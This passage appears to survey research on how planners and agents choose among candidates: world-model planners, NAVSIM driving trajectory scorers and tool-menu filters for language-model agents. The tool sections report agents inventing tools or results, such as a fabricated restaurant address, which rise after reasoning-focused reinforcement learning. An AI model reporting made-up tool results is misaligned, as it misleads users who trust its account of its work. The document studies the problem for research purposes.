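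A larger search also changes which candidates are considered, so the researchers controlled for this by having DINO-WM choose from random subsets of a fixed set of executed candidates. On PushT, the model's choice from all 900 candidates solved 69% of the tasks, close to an oracle's 73%. On Metaworld, the candidates were 30 action sequences from demonstrations that began and ended with the robot's hand in similar positions. A successful sequence was available in 95% of the tasks, but the model picked one in only 50%, compared with 45% for a random pick. Applying the same cost function to real outcomes would have raised the model's success rate from 50% to 80%.

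The effect of a larger pool depended on how well the model ranked the sequences. Increasing the pool to 30 raised success from 47% to 63% on the Metaworld tasks where it ranked them best, but lowered success from 42% to 32% where it ranked them worst. This is direct evidence that selecting from a larger pool can make choices worse when nothing else changes, although the researchers did this analysis after seeing their main results.

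Changing only the predictor can also change the type of failure. Jia and colleagues tested DINO-WM on 32 PushT tasks, reducing only the numerical precision of its predictor. Scoring failures rose from 22% of all failures at full precision to 80% at six bits and 100% at three bits.

The remedies that worked therefore differed between PushT and Metaworld. On PushT, adding 100 demonstration sequences to the final pool raised the number of solved tasks from 62 to 78 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 82 with JEPA-WM. All 30 of the additional tasks solved had been search failures. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, executing the average of 30 demonstration sequences without using a world model solved 127, while letting a world model choose one of the same 30 sequences solved at most 87.

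Reaching that average requires dense demonstrations and the hand's goal position to find suitable sequences. Without the goal position, the method solved only 13 tasks. Developers also don't need the labels to choose between remedies, because comparing success rates on development tasks led to the same choices.

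## Driving planners that rank candidate trajectories

Many planners for self-driving cars also choose among possible futures, but they score the candidates without predicting future images. A generator proposes trajectories, each typically a list of eight positions and headings for the next four seconds. A learned scorer uses the current camera images to predict each trajectory's safety, progress and comfort. The car follows the trajectory with the highest predicted score.

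Some generators produce a few dozen trajectories for each scene. Others use a fixed vocabulary of thousands of trajectories, usually made by grouping similar recordings of human driving. A fixed vocabulary has a coverage gap wherever the right manoeuvre falls between two entries, for example when the car has to pass a parked van with little room.

### How NAVSIM scores a trajectory

Researchers often test these planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Its main test set, Navtest, has 12,146 scenes, and its original measure is the predictive driver model score (PDMS):

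$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays within the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC checks that the car is never about to hit something, and C measures comfort. Papers usually report the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

An at-fault collision normally sets NC to zero, which makes the whole score zero because NC multiplies everything else. A trajectory that makes full progress but hits a crossing car therefore scores 0. A trajectory that passes every other check scores 91.7 if it earns 0.8 for progress, and 58.3 if it makes no progress.

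Nearly identical trajectories can therefore have very different true values. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stopping scene in which moving the requested endpoint sideways by 5 centimetres changed the score from 100 to 0. The band of high-scoring endpoints was only 30 centimetres wide. A scorer that misjudges such a boundary by a few centimetres can be wrong by 100 points.

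NAVSIM scores a trajectory by simulating a controller that follows it for four seconds. The simulation is non-reactive, meaning other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. A driver who would have braked for a merging car does not brake in the simulation, so the score can penalise a manoeuvre that would have been safe. It can also miss a danger that arises only when other drivers react. The benchmark uses recorded movements that a scorer in the car could not know in advance, so part of the gap between the scorer's pick and the oracle choice comes from unavoidable uncertainty about the future.

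A higher score does not necessarily mean better driving. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang et al., 2026) lists a score of 94.8 for the human drivers, who had no collisions and never left the drivable area but lost points for progress. DriveTTO scores 95.5 despite some collisions and road departures, because it makes more progress.

NAVSIM's second version has an extended score, EPDMS, which adds factors for driving direction and traffic lights and terms for lane keeping and the consistency of successive plans. A harder test set, Navhard, combines 450 original scenes with 5,462 synthetic continuations. The test set gives the most weight to continuations that start close to where the planner's trajectory ended.

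### More candidates and worse choices

Rao and colleagues tested how a larger candidate pool affects selection in six published planners. They took 64 candidates per scene from each planner and added 960 new ones. They then used the scorer from DrivoR, one of the six planners, to choose from each planner's pool. The table gives changes in PDMS. Its last column compares selection by two scorers with selection by one, using the larger pool in both cases.

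| Planner | Best available, full bank cut to 64 | Best available, 960 added | One scorer's pick, 960 added | Two scorers instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTRS | −6.02 | +1.47 | −1.49 | +1.77 |
| GTRS | −3.46 | +0.50 | −1.50 | +1.45 |
| Hydra-MDP | −3.21 | +0.49 | −1.75 | +1.85 |
| iPad | no cut | +0.36 | −1.88 | +2.34 |
| RAP-DINO | no cut | +0.45 | −1.49 | +2.25 |
| DrivoR | no cut | +0.22 | −1.89 | +2.18 |

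Adding candidates raised every planner's best available score by 0.22 to 1.47 points but lowered the score of the selected trajectory by 1.49 to 1.89 points. The larger pools still contained all the original candidates, so the decline must come from scoring errors.

The researchers made 384 of the 960 new candidates by randomly changing endpoints, path shapes, timing and controls. They found the other 576 with a short search that steered towards candidates DrivoR's scorer rated highly. Such a search tends to find trajectories that the scorer overrates, so the results do not show how much harm 960 random candidates would have done.

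The first column of numbers shows a coverage gap for the final scorer, caused by an earlier scoring error. ZTRS, GTRS and Hydra-MDP share a vocabulary of 16,384 trajectories, and the best trajectory in it scored 99.88 on average. Keeping only each planner's top 64 reduced the best available score by 3.2 to 6.0 points, because the first ranking had discarded better trajectories. The 960 new candidates recovered only 14% to 24% of the loss.

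The other three planners generate just 64 trajectories per scene, and their best candidates averaged between 98.3 and 99.5. Coverage gaps therefore lowered their scores by less than two points on this benchmark. Scoring errors had a larger effect in a similar planner that Ang and colleagues studied, where the best candidate averaged 99.4 and the selected one averaged 94.5.

### Selection by two scorers

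Rao and colleagues' remedy is to require agreement between the scorers of two separately trained planners, DrivoR and ChainFlow. Each scorer compares a candidate $c$ with the current plan $b$, and the candidate's rank depends on the smaller predicted gain:

$$q(c)=\min\bigl(S_1(c)-S_1(b),\;S_2(c)-S_2(b)\bigr).$$

Suppose the two scorers predict gains of 9 and −1 for one candidate and 3 and 2 for another. The first scorer alone would choose the first candidate. The joint rule rejects it and chooses the second, much as a conservative ensemble of reward models would.

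A trajectory's learned score can depend on the other trajectories in the pool, so both scorers evaluate the candidate and the current plan alongside the same set of others. Changing that set reversed the sign of the predicted gain in about 5% of DrivoR's comparisons and 7% to 9% of ChainFlow's.

On the enlarged pools, joint selection scored 1.45 to 2.34 points higher than DrivoR's scorer alone, with the number of replaced plans held equal, which roughly offset the damage from the extra candidates. But when two scorers were used on both pool sizes, adding the 960 candidates changed the result by only −0.17 to +0.36 points. The second scorer prevented most of the harm but made little use of the better trajectories.

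A second scorer can rank the candidates differently or veto a bad replacement. To test ranking, Rao and colleagues forced both methods to replace the current plan, and joint ranking gained 1.45 to 2.35 points. To test the veto, they let DrivoR's scorer propose the replacement and used the second scorer only to accept or reject it, which gained 1.21 to 2.03 points. These gains overlap, so the combined gain is smaller than their sum. In the complete DriveTTO system, changing the ranking rule made almost no difference as long as both scorers could still veto a replacement.

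These gains may overstate the benefit of a second scorer. The 576 adapted candidates came from a search that targeted errors in DrivoR's scorer but not in ChainFlow's, so ChainFlow's scorer was unusually likely to catch them. A search against both scorers would favour errors they share.

### Failures recovered and introduced

The complete DriveTTO system searches for better trajectories near the planner's own proposals. It first looks for a better endpoint, then adjusts the path, timing and controls, and then blends the results. The table shows average results over three Navtest runs that started from ChainFlow's plans, 198 of which scored zero. A large loss is a drop of more than 20 points from the original plan's score.

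| Method | PDMS | Zero scores recovered | New zero scores | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plans | 94.88 | – | – | – |
| Simple search | 95.10 | 16.7 | 1.3 | 11 |
| DriveTTO | 95.51 | 101.7 | 41.0 | 118 |
| DriveTTO, early check added | 95.39 | 51.7 | 16.3 | 52 |
| DriveTTO, final check added | 95.06 | 10.7 | 3.3 | 21 |

DriveTTO raised the scores of about half of the failed plans above zero and cut the overall share of zero scores from 1.63% to 1.13%. It also introduced two new failures for every five it recovered. In the 118 scenes with large losses, the original plans averaged 92.5 and the replacements averaged 40.5, so the system mostly damaged plans that were good to begin with. The simple search, which applies the cross-entropy method to small control changes, recovered about 12 failures for each new one but did not fix most failures.

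DriveTTO accepts some harmful changes because it does not always compare a new trajectory with the original plan. One scorer selects the new endpoint, the other selects the first blend, and later steps compare candidates with that blend, so an early mistake can persist. An early check that requires both scorers to prefer the first blend to the original plan more than halved the large losses, but it also halved the number of recovered failures.

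The final check accepts the finished trajectory only if both scorers rate it above the original, and it rejected about nine in ten of the successful recoveries. One likely reason is that ChainFlow's scorer had chosen the original plan, so it rarely rates another trajectory higher. Requiring agreement therefore helps keep good plans from being replaced, but it also retains bad plans when either scorer wrongly rates them above the alternative.

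DriveTTO scored higher than DrivoR on the whole of Navhard (57.1 against 54.6) but lower on a warm-up subset of eight groups of scenes (57.9 against 61.6). Eight groups are too few to show why the result reversed. The researchers also used evaluation scenes to choose their settings, so the gains need confirmation on new recordings.

In HUGSIM, a simulator in which each plan changes what the car sees next, a basic version of DriveTTO completed 52.5% of the route on average, compared with 48.2% for DrivoR. But the simulator pauses until each plan is ready, so these scores don't reflect planning delays. DriveTTO's encoding and search took a median of 1.31 seconds on Navtest, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 18 metres in that time.

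### Imitated trajectories and rule-based scores

The two stages of a driving planner usually learn from different signals. The generator learns to reproduce the one trajectory that a human driver took, while the scorer learns to predict the benchmark's rule-based scores. A candidate very close to the human trajectory can still touch the kerb, and safe candidates can be far from it.

In another study, *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the DriveTTO team measured this mismatch by smoothly deforming recorded human trajectories and scoring the results. About 49% of the variants scored 100 and 34% scored zero. The team then kept only high-scoring variants that passed further safety and tracking checks. In 55% of the scenes where any variants remained, at least one outscored the human driver. When the human scored below 95, slow progress was almost always the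 only reason. Training a generator only to imitate people does not reward it for proposing these faster alternatives.

Their planner generates 64 trajectories and then refines each one. When they trained the refinement stage on nearby screened variants instead of the human trajectory, the best candidate's score rose from 96.94 to 99.77. The selected trajectory's score rose about half as much, from 93.24 to 94.75.

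Refinement also changes which scorer works best. The researchers trained one scorer on the initial proposals and another on the refined trajectories, then tested each scorer on both fixed pools. The table gives the average PDMS of the selected trajectories.

| Scorer | Initial proposals | Refined trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on initial proposals | 94.42 | 93.53 |
| Trained on refined trajectories | 93.86 | 94.72 |

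Each scorer did best on candidates from its own training stage. In a sample of 128 scenes, refinement raised the average candidate's score from 75.2 to 81.1. But adding refinement while keeping the old scorer would have lowered the final result by 0.89 points. The newer scorer also receives video features, which may explain part of its lead on refined trajectories. It did worse than the old scorer on the initial proposals despite this extra information, so the change in candidates seems to matter too. The comparison uses only one training run per configuration.

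As a generator learns from a scorer's preferences and improves its candidates, it can move away from those on which the scorer was accurate. When Ang and colleagues updated the two together without alternating, PDMS fell below 10. Their full method, which reached 94.5, alternates between fitting the scorer to true scores on the current candidates and then training the generator towards the candidates the scorer favours.

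Their analysis explains why refitting helps. Suppose each training round moves at most a share $\rho$ of the generator's probability to different trajectories. A scorer refitted every round is at most $\rho$ out of date when the generator changes, while one trained only once can be $t\rho$ out of date after $t$ rounds. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\rho=0.01$, the average added error over ten rounds is at most 0.01 with refitting and 0.055 without it. These are worst-case bounds, so a scorer trained only once may add less error than this.

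### When wider pools helped

In Ang and colleagues' CLOVER system, more varied candidates led to a better selected trajectory. During training, the generator learned to cover up to eight high-scoring alternatives per scene in addition to the human trajectory. The average distance between its 64 candidates rose from 1.8 to 6.0 metres. The candidates also became worse on average, with the number scoring below 50 rising from 9.1 to 12.2 per scene, but the selected trajectory's PDMS rose from 93.7 to 94.1.

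The alternating stage then cut the number of low-scoring candidates to 6.8 and raised the selected score to 94.5. The best available score fell slightly, from 99.8 to 99.4, so the last improvement came from better choices among typical candidates, not better coverage.

Ang and colleagues also checked whether high predicted scores identify good trajectories. Only 35% of all proposals had a perfect true score, compared with 70% of those with a predicted score of at least 0.95. But these figures combine proposals from all scenes, so part of the difference may come from the scorer giving higher scores in easy scenes, which does not help it rank trajectories within one scene.

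Increasing the number of proposals from 32 to 64 raised CLOVER's score from 93.9 to 94.5, but 96 proposals gave no further gain (94.4). Greater variety also made successive plans less consistent, because the scorer rates each trajectory separately and its choice can switch between trajectories with nearly equal scores. Only 35% of plans met the consistency requirement of the extended score (EPDMS). Penalising distance from a simpler planner's trajectory raised this to 75.5% and the overall EPDMS from 89.3 to 90.4, although progress fell.

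Tests with dense vocabularies provide stronger evidence for larger pools. In *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Hydra-MDP's EPDMS rose each time the vocabulary doubled, from 85.0 with 1,024 trajectories to 87.4 with 16,384. The system ran out of memory at 32,768.

Their own planner avoids this limit by storing paths and speeds separately. Combining 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles gives 262,144 trajectories. It first scores the paths and speed profiles separately, keeps 20 of each, and then scores the 400 combinations in detail. For the EPDMS tests, it keeps only ten speed profiles, which leaves 200 combinations. EPDMS rose from 88.7 with a quarter of the full vocabulary to 90.1 with all of it.

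These results are compatible with the DriveTTO pool test. Sun and colleagues trained the scorer with the vocabulary it would use, whereas the DriveTTO test gave an existing scorer new candidates, many of them adjusted to score well with it. In SparseDriveV2, the first filtering step also favours paths and speeds close to human driving, and only a small number of combinations reach the final ranking. A larger vocabulary therefore improves coverage without giving the final scorer a much larger pool to rank.

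In *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer called GTRS-Dense on 16,384 fixed trajectories, then tested the same scorer on Navhard with several pools of candidates, with mixed results. Some pools included 100 trajectories that the scorer had not seen in training. These came from a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into trajectories suited to the scene.

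| Candidates at test time | EPDMS |
|---|---|
| 100 generated, random choice | 25.6 |
| 100 generated | 36.7 |
| 16,384 fixed | 39.7 |
| 16,384 fixed and 100 generated | 40.8 |
| 8,192 fixed and 100 generated | 42.0 |

The scorer learned something that carried over to unfamiliar trajectories, since it beat a random choice among them by 11.1 points. Adding these trajectories to the full vocabulary also helped, but so did switching to the smaller vocabulary, by 1.2 points.

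The advantage of the smaller vocabulary came entirely from the synthetic continuations, where the score rose from 52.7 to 57.3. On the original scenes, the score fell from 77.4 to 71.8. Li and colleagues suggest that a simpler vocabulary generalises better to the synthetic images, which are blurred and distorted and were not in the training data. A larger pool may therefore improve results where the scorer is accurate but worsen them where its input is unfamiliar. Randomly hiding half of the vocabulary in each training batch raised the result with the smaller vocabulary from 42.0 to 43.4, probably because the scorer relied less on particular sets of trajectories.

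Developers can also expand the scorer's training pool without changing the generator. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* for two planners, DiffusionDrive, which proposes 20 trajectories per scene, and MeanFuser, which proposes 8. Most of these proposals are safe, so they give a scorer few examples of where a safe trajectory becomes unsafe. The researchers added examples by moving the human trajectory sideways towards the edge of the road or forwards towards the vehicle ahead. Where possible, they created one near miss and three increasingly severe violations in each direction.

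The table compares scorers trained with and without these examples. In the random control, the researchers added the same number of randomly sampled trajectories. All the trained scorers chose from the planner's original proposals.

| Selection method | DiffusionDrive, EPDMS | MeanFuser, EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's own choice | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| Scorer trained on the planner's proposals | 89.71 | 90.12 |
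| With random trajectories added | 89.72 | 90.22 |
| With boundary trajectories added | 90.05 | 90.41 |

The random trajectories made little difference, so the gain depended on which examples the researchers added, not just how many. With MeanFuser, the car followed a trajectory that failed a collision, road-boundary or other rule check in 3.35% of scenes, down from 3.70%. Progress and lane keeping became slightly worse for both planners. The boundary examples closed only 5.5% of DiffusionDrive's remaining gap to the best available score and 6.9% of MeanFuser's.

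## Agents that choose from a restricted tool menu

In several driving planners, a first ranking cut thousands of trajectories to 64 and discarded some of the best ones. Language-model agents run a similar risk when software limits the tools they can see. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to search a calendar or send an email, and its description takes up space in the model's input. Anthropic's developer guide *Tool search tool* estimates that the tools of five common services can use about 55,000 tokens (word fragments) before the agent does any work. It also says that Claude picks the right tool much less reliably once more than 30 to 50 are available. Developers therefore often filter the full registry of tools and give the agent a short menu.

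Here the filter is the generator and the agent is the selector. Unlike most selectors, the agent can name a tool that is not on the menu or does not exist, because it writes its tool calls as text.

### Building a menu for one calendar task

In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) compare several filters on the request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM". Every tool in their registry has a contract that lists the facts the tool requires and those it produces. At the start, the system knows the date, a description of the event and the new time. The tool that updates events also requires the event's identifier, which the agent can get only from the search tool, so the agent has to search before it updates.

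A keyword filter could fill a five-tool menu with tools for creating, reading, updating and deleting events and for checking availability. The menu would then have a coverage gap, because the search tool would be missing, and it would include update and delete tools that the agent cannot use properly yet.

A precondition filter shows every tool that can run now. If $s$ is the set of known facts and $R_i$ is the set that tool $i$ requires, the filter shows tool $i$ when $R_i \subseteq s$. The search tool passes this test and the update tool doesn't. But a tool for creating events may also pass, and calling it would leave the user with two dentist appointments.

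A causal filter also uses the facts $E_i$ that each tool produces. Calling tool $i$ changes the known facts from $s$ to $s \cup E_i$, so the filter can work out where a sequence of calls would lead. It tries all sequences of one tool, then all sequences of two, and so on, until the known facts include the goal. Here it finds

$$\{\text{date, description, new time}\}\xrightarrow{\ \text{search}\ }\{\ldots,\text{event ID}\}\xrightarrow{\ \text{update}\ }\{\ldots,\text{event updated}\}.$$

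The filter then shows only the first tool of the shortest sequence. The agent sees the search tool, calls it, and next sees only the update tool. If no sequence reaches the goal, the menu is empty and the task counts as a failure. A looser version shows the whole sequence at once, in this case both tools.

### Smaller menus did not help by themselves

Suresh Babu and Iyer compared these filters on simulated office tasks in two experiments. *ToolChoiceConfusion* used 102 tasks, 100 tools and four models in 2,448 runs. *ToolMenuBench*, which followed in June 2026, used seven models and registries of 25, 100 and 250 tools in 26,460 runs. It added six kinds of distractors, which are plausible but wrong tools, and tested them mixed and one kind at a time. The table uses the mixed setting, which had 630 runs per filter. A premature action is a call made before the task is ready for it.

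| Menu | Success, ToolChoice-Confusion | Tools shown | Success, ToolMenuBench | Tools shown | Premature actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 83% | 100 | 32.1% | 125 | 0.04 |
| Keyword top five | 61% | 5 | 22.1% | 4.8 | 0.87 |
| Keyword top ten | 72% | 10 | 22.4% | 9.5 | 0.63 |
| Preconditions met | 65% | 5.7 | 24.0% | 26.0 | 0 |
| Whole causal path | 99% | 1.9 | 24.0% | 26.2 | 0 |
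| Next causal step | 99% | 1.0 | 85.7% | 0.99 | 0 |

*The last column refers to ToolMenuBench.*

When agents can see every tool, there is no coverage gap, but the agents in ToolMenuBench still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks under this condition, so those failures came from the agents' choices. The keyword filters removed most of the distractors but lowered the success rate. In both experiments, success rose as the keyword menu grew from five tools to ten, and rose again when the agent saw every tool. This suggests that losing needed tools hurt the agents more than removing distractors helped them. Counting how often the needed tool was on the menu would test this directly. ToolMenuBench defines this measure but omits it from its main comparison of filters.

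The rise in premature actions from 0.04 to 0.87 per task fits the same explanation. The instructions required the agent to make exactly one tool call, or to stop if the task was complete. An agent that needed the search tool and couldn't see it had no approved way to report the problem, so it would tend to call another tool. The rise may be less alarming than it looks, because ToolMenuBench counts any call made before its preconditions hold, including an attempt to read an event the agent has not yet found. *ToolChoiceConfusion* counted only actions such as sending, updating and deleting, and found a rate of 0.03 both with all tools and with the keyword top five.

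The precondition filter is a cleaner test of selection because, if the contracts are correct, its menu always includes the next tool in the intended sequence. Yet agents did worse with it than with the full registry in both experiments, so hiding tools that could not run yet evidently did not make the choice easier. This is possibly because seeing those tools had helped agents work out what later steps would require. For example, an agent that can see that an update tool requires an event identifier has a reason to search for one. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

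### How much of the choice the filter made

The causal filter's menu held an average of 0.99 tools, so the agent usually had one option. The jump from 32.1% to 85.7% is therefore little evidence of how well agents choose from a good menu. The filter had already planned the task, using hand-written contracts and a goal expressed in the same vocabulary, so it acted as the generator and also made nearly all of the selector's choices. A simple program that always called the visible tool would have been a useful control, but the researchers did not include one.

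The two causal menus in ToolMenuBench show how much success depended on removing the agents' choice of tool. Agents given the whole-path menu succeeded in only 24.0% of runs, although the same kind of menu had matched the next-step menu in *ToolChoiceConfusion*. The earlier version listed the tools on one shortest path, while the later one listed every tool that might appear on some valid path. This looser rule admitted 26 tools on average, about as many as the precondition filter, so knowing which tools could contribute to the goal was of little use to the agents.

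Some agents were unreliable even with a one-tool menu. Four of the seven models succeeded in 95.6% to 100% of runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nova 2 Pro and Nova Premier succeeded in only 62.2% to 74.4% and made more than one wrong call per task. These wrong calls are unlikely to have come from choosing between visible tools. The agents may have called tools that were not on the menu, or the filter may sometimes have shown a tool that did not fit the intended sequence.

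Stronger agents also depended less on the filter to complete tasks. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of tasks with all 100 tools and 94% with the causal menu, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 completed all of them either way. For Sonnet 4, the main benefit was that token use fell from 24,858 to 1,819 per task.

The causal filter has a clearer advantage in limiting risk. ToolMenuBench labels tools that delete, send or share things as risky. An agent saw such tools 207 times per task when all tools were visible and 0.7 times under the causal filter, counting a tool again at each step where it appeared. This reduction does not depend on the agent's judgement.

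Hand-written contracts are hard to maintain for thousands of tools. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had a language model infer them from documentation and records of earlier tool use. With these contracts, agents completed 98.0% of the 102 tasks, compared with 99.0% with hand-written ones. But the records came mainly from successful runs of the benchmark's own tasks, so they contained the steps that the filter had to find, and a new tool would have no such records.

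Errors in a contract can cause either kind of gap. Suppose the contract for the calendar search describes its output as a list of results but omits the event identifier. The filter then finds no path to the update tool and shows an empty menu, although both tools work. If a contract omits a requirement, the filter may offer the tool too early.

### When the needed tool is missing

A fixed menu length creates measurable gaps in coverage. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) used ToolBench, a collection of 3,251 tools. A shortlist of five contained the right tool for 64.7% of requests, but it could not include the right tool when that tool ranked between sixth and twentieth. A system that learned to vary the list's length found the right tool for 16.7% of these lower-ranked cases, though its overall coverage was slightly lower, at 61.9%.

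Another approach is to let the agent search for tools while it works. The agent then partly controls its own candidate generator and can search again with different words if the first menu is poor. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, searching for tools this way raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope when this search goes wrong. The benchmark has 1,665 tools and 327 retail tasks, each of which takes at least five different tool calls. The agent describes what it needs, and a retriever returns up to 30 tools. In the harder versions, the retriever replaces some of the needed tools with substitutes, but at least one working sequence of tools always remains. A substitute may return an error message, return a useless value without warning, or do a related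 but different job.

GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks without replacements. It solved about 30% when only one working sequence remained, and 11.4% when that sequence was the longest one available. The missing tools removed the easier routes, and the agents often failed to find the remaining ones. Every task was still solvable, so there was no blind-spot floor like the one for generated patches.

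Many of the failures were selection errors. In failed runs, 78.0% of unhelpful calls came after the agent had already retrieved a tool that would have advanced the task (71.1% with replacements). A larger menu alone would not have prevented those calls. The agents tended to use tools from their latest searches, although the useful ones had often appeared earlier. Encouraging them to continue after a wrong answer, up to five times, raised accuracy by less than five percentage points for most models.

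The most harmful filter gaps were those that let through tools that failed silently. After receiving a useless value, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund, agents passed it to a later tool in 42.2% of cases, but they never passed on an error message. Tools that did a different job were less of a problem, making up at most 3% of the substitutes that agents called.

Agents also differed in how they ended a failed task. Excluding formatting errors, GPT-5.4 said it could not determine the answer in 77.3% of its failures without replacements, although its instructions stated that every task was solvable. Llama-3.3-70B returned a wrong value in 81.7% of its failures under the same conditions. Giving up was a mistake on this benchmark, but it would be correct if the needed tool did not exist.

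### Does reasoning training make agents invent tools?

The menu experiments and PlanBench-XL vary what the agent can see, but not how strongly its training pushed it towards completing tasks. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) varies the strength of that push and measures what agents do when no suitable tool is available.

The researchers wrote requests that each required a specific tool, covering 296 tools in all. They tested the agent first with no tools and then with one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the correct response was to say that the necessary tool was missing. A second language model judged whether the agent had invented a tool or a result, or had misused the irrelevant tool. When a user asked for a restaurant's address, for example, Qwen2.5-7B reported using a tool it did not have and gave an address in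 "Foodville, USA".

The researchers then trained the same model by reinforcement learning on multi-step tool tasks. One version had to write out its reasoning before each call, and the other called tools directly. Both used the same data and rewards. The researchers also tried two remedies on the reasoning version: an instruction not to use tools the user had not provided, and preference training, which used pairs of better and worse responses to teach the model to admit when a tool was missing.

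| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination, no tools | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The training tasks always came with the tools needed to solve them, so training rewarded the model for finding an answer and gave it no incentive to learn to decline. The test required it to recognise that the menu held no answer. The same kind of mismatch between training and test objectives also affects other selectors.

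Hallucination also rose when the researchers trained the model only on GSM8K's school math problems, so the increase was not just a carryover from tool training. A general decline in instruction following does not explain the increase either. After training with reasoning, the model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

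The comparison with direct tool training is less conclusive than it looks. Training with reasoning raised the score on tool tasks by 0.23, and training without it by only 0.06. The model trained without reasoning may have hallucinated less partly because training had changed it less. A fairer comparison would use an earlier checkpoint of the reasoning model with a score of about 0.28. The researchers could make this comparison because they saved checkpoints throughout training.

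Other models showed an effect in the same direction, but it was often much smaller. With no tools available, the hallucination rate was 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17.6% for its reasoning counterpart R1. For Kimi K2, it was 1.0% without reasoning training and 4.4% with it. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, only about four more responses out of 296. Some models showed larger differences in the test with an irrelevant tool, but there the reasoning models also had different instructions, which told them to think before calling a function.

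Yin and colleagues found that preference training to reduce hallucination removed about half of the agent's gain on tool tasks. They tried only two remedies on one small model, so their results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes the agent less useful.

Newer models can do much better on simple cases. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks. In one category, the first task was possible and the second lacked a necessary tool. A model passed only if it completed the first and declined the second, so a model that always refused would pass none. The average pass rate was 67%, the highest of the eight categories, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96.7%. Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined every impossible task whose possible version they had completed. Newer models did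 not always do better, though. GPT-5.1 passed 40.5% of the pairs, compared with 72.8% for the older GPT-5. The category has fewer than 40 pairs. The study also did not vary reasoning training, so it does not contradict the effect that the earlier experiment found.

### Calls that menu filters never examine

Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, argues that a filter that decides which tools to show cannot stop an agent from calling a tool that does not exist. The paper makes the same argument about permission checks that rely on a tool's contract, since an invented tool has no contract to check. Iyer proposes comparing every call with the registry before any other check, and rejecting it if the tool does not exist or the arguments don't fit.

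To see how often the problem arises, Iyer gave ten models 60 prompts designed to provoke faulty calls. Each model answered every prompt twice, once through an interface that forces calls to match the declared tools and once by writing the call as free text. The models made 322 faulty calls, most of which named a real tool but used it wrongly. They called invented tools 3 times through the interface and 34 times in free text. Because the prompts were deliberately difficult, these counts do not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

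The paper also reports that a system without the registry check would execute all 322 calls and a system with it would execute none. Both results follow from the paper's assumptions that the first system runs any call that nothing rejects and the second rejects exactly these calls. In practice, an invented tool usually has no code to run. The more likely harm is that the agent reports a made-up result, as with the restaurant address, or that the software substitutes a real tool that may be the wrong one. The check also cannot catch a well-formed call to the wrong real tool, which is an ordinary selection error.

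*ToolRLA* (2026) combined a registry check with training. The system listed the valid tools at every step and returned an error message when the agent named an unknown one. About 5% of the training conversations showed an agent recovering from such an error. After reinforcement learning, calls to invented tools had fallen from about 8% to under 1%. The result does not separate the effect of training from the effect of the other measures, but it shows that reinforcement learning for tool use does not always increase invented calls.
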